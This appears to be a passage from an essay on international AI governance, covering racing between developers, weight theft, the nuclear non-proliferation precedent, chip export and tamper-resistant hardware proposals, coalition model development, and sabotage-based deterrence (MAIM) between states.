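Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the better model gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster. They race when the risk is low, the leader holds back when it is high, and either can happen in between. If a firm can hide its newest capabilities until it deploys them, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Laboratories do keep their best models private for months. The result is consistent with Stafford and Trager, who showed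 only that some deals survive secrecy.

Neither model includes theft. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard can cheat only by doing research, which is expensive and may reveal the cheating. Stealing is much cheaper, so real laggards would be more tempted to accept shared technology and steal the rest.

Theft might also make the leader more willing to bargain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that theft or distillation could wipe out much of a leader's advantage, which makes racing less attractive. A leader that can't protect its lead has more reason to trade part of it for restraint, and better security would weaken that reason.

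### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager's main historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. Many of those countries objected to accepting permanent second-class status with nothing in return. Some had bargaining power because a 1958 American intelligence estimate had judged them capable of building a bomb within a decade. The final text of June 1968 promised the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses.

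Only nine countries now have nuclear weapons, though about forty could build them. Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in this. They argue that the nuclear powers made concessions because a few countries were close to a bomb, and that most others signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they were not. The historian Dane Swango disagrees, arguing that in 1968 the United States was not committed to helping countries that gave up the bomb, and that it also shared technology with some that never signed. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was still essential to winning support for the treaty. American security guarantees mattered too, and AI has no obvious equivalent.

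Civilian nuclear assistance sometimes aided weapons programmes. Stafford and Trager cite several studies, including one by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, which found that countries receiving such assistance were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A country that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to seek civilian help, so the assistance may not explain the whole difference. Fuhrmann also found that joining the NPT made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's test, most major suppliers made such commitments a condition of their help.

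Hosted access to AI carries less of this danger than a reactor does. It is more like selling a country electricity from a power station abroad, while giving the country the weights is closer to giving it the reactor. The electricity comparison is imperfect, because a customer can train a model on another model's answers but can't learn to build a power station by studying the electricity.

NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, doubts that arms control suits AI, which it calls a general-purpose capability rather than a weapon that governments can count and cap. Uranium for a power station needs further enrichment before it can fuel a bomb, and inspectors can look for that step. An AI model, however, can use the same skill to repair a network or break into it.

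In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes controlling chips instead. Countries in his Secure Chips Agreement would export large numbers of advanced AI chips only to states that met an international agency's safety and security standards. Chips suit such a treaty because nobody can copy them like a file, and old chips soon become outdated. Their production is also concentrated, with many steps depending on a single company. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

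Such an agreement would make it harder for outsiders to use stolen weights across an economy, though an intelligence agency needs only a few sets of chips to use them. Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling, cause resentment of a two-tier system and increase tension with China.

### Sharing benefits without sharing weights

A producer state could share some of the benefits of AI while keeping the weights. Dennis and colleagues consider sharing chips and other inputs, use of finished models, and a portion of the profits. Sharing profits reveals no technology, but it doesn't help a ministry find flaws in its software. Chips do more for a country's independence, but they could bring the country close enough to the frontier that it joins a race it would otherwise have avoided.

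Guaranteed hosted access is the easiest of these offers to make, and governments could subsidise it for poorer countries. But the guarantee is hard to make believable. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe hardware that might make it credible. Each AI chip would have a second processor that enforced agreed rules, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. A developer could put its model on another state's chips permanently. The state could use the model in private, but the hardware would stop it from extracting the weights or removing the safeguards. If this worked, a dependent state would no longer fear being surveilled or cut off.

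Nobody has yet built such chips to a standard that rival governments would trust. Aarne and Petrie think existing commercial designs would probably be too weak, and suggest that rival blocs design a new one together or each supply overlapping parts. They also propose that inspectors closely examine one in every thousand finished devices. If a government had slipped in 1,000 doctored devices to build a secret cluster, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. But one doctored device may be enough to extract a model, and the inspectors would have a 0.1 per cent chance of catching it.

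Private use would also hide distillation from the provider, so the rules on the chip would have to limit copying.

### Developing a model together

A coalition that built its own frontier model would need American ones much less. Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership in which members share a few core research sites and contribute money, chips, data or staff. They project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and a leading cluster $20.6 billion. Leicht's estimate of about $500 billion is far higher, mainly because it covers a whole programme over four years. The lower figures show what it might cost to build one model, and his is a better guide to the cost of staying at the frontier.

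The members would still have to decide who holds the weights. If each got a copy, none could be cut off by its partners, but the weights would be only as secure as the most careless member kept them. If a central body ran the model for everyone, the weights would be easier to protect, but each member would depend on the others for access.

Joint development could even make theft more tempting for a while. A coalition with large clusters and a model slightly behind the frontier would gain far more from American research secrets than its members would today. Most members would be American allies with a lot to lose from getting caught, so the temptation might never lead to theft.

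Belfield prefers a US-led project in which allies take part in frontier training at highly secure facilities. This would spare the allies the cost of catching up but leave them exposed to changes in US policy.

| Arrangement | Could a producer state cut it off? | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed hosted access | Yes, at some financial or diplomatic cost | Answers that a copier can train on |
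| Model on tamper-resistant chips | No, if the hardware works | Answers, and the weights if someone defeats one chip |
| Share of AI profits | Yes | No technology |
| Coalition's own model | It could withhold new chips, but not the model | The coalition's weights and methods |

The tamper-resistant chips would come closest to giving a dependent state what it might otherwise steal. Until they exist, the best combination is probably hosted access with an open-weight model in reserve. None of these arrangements would give a near rival a lead.

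### Sabotage as an alternative to theft

A near rival that can't buy access to frontier models or steal them could try to hold the leader back. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any state that tries to dominate AI alone should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating steps that include launching cyberattacks and deliberately corrupting models, and end with destroying data centres or chip factories. The threat of sabotage alone might deter states from provocative projects.

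In a two-way race, sabotage that delays the leader by three months could help a rival about as much as gaining three months through theft, and the saboteur needs no chips to benefit. But sabotage is harder to hide than copying a file and more likely to start a war. It may also destroy what a thief would want to take, so a rival that is successfully stealing a laboratory's models has good reason not to attack that laboratory's data centres. A state that depends on access to a model would also gain little from wrecking the service that provides it.

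Deterrence also requires each side to know how close the other is to a dangerous breakthrough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but an AI breakthrough may be visible only to people inside one company. A government that misjudged its rival's progress might attack a harmless project or act too late. Strong security could make such mistakes more likely, because measures that keep spies from stealing weights also keep them from reporting on progress.

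Other critics worry that MAIM would make conflict more likely, and that states could not agree on which projects justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the pursuit of superintelligence creates these tensions with or without MAIM, and that stabilising measures could turn the impulse to sabotage into deterrence. The reply is persuasive about where the danger comes from, but the leader's progress would still be just as hard to see.

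Aarne and Petrie suggest a milder version, in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing power through licences built into the chips. They don't expect states to use this power regularly. It is meant to give a lagging state enough leverage to make the leader slow down or share. In Stafford and Trager's terms, the laggard would keep its threat however far behind it fell, and the leader wouldn't have to hand over its research. But the leader would have to accept this arrangement while still ahead, and the further ahead it was, the less reason it would have to agree.
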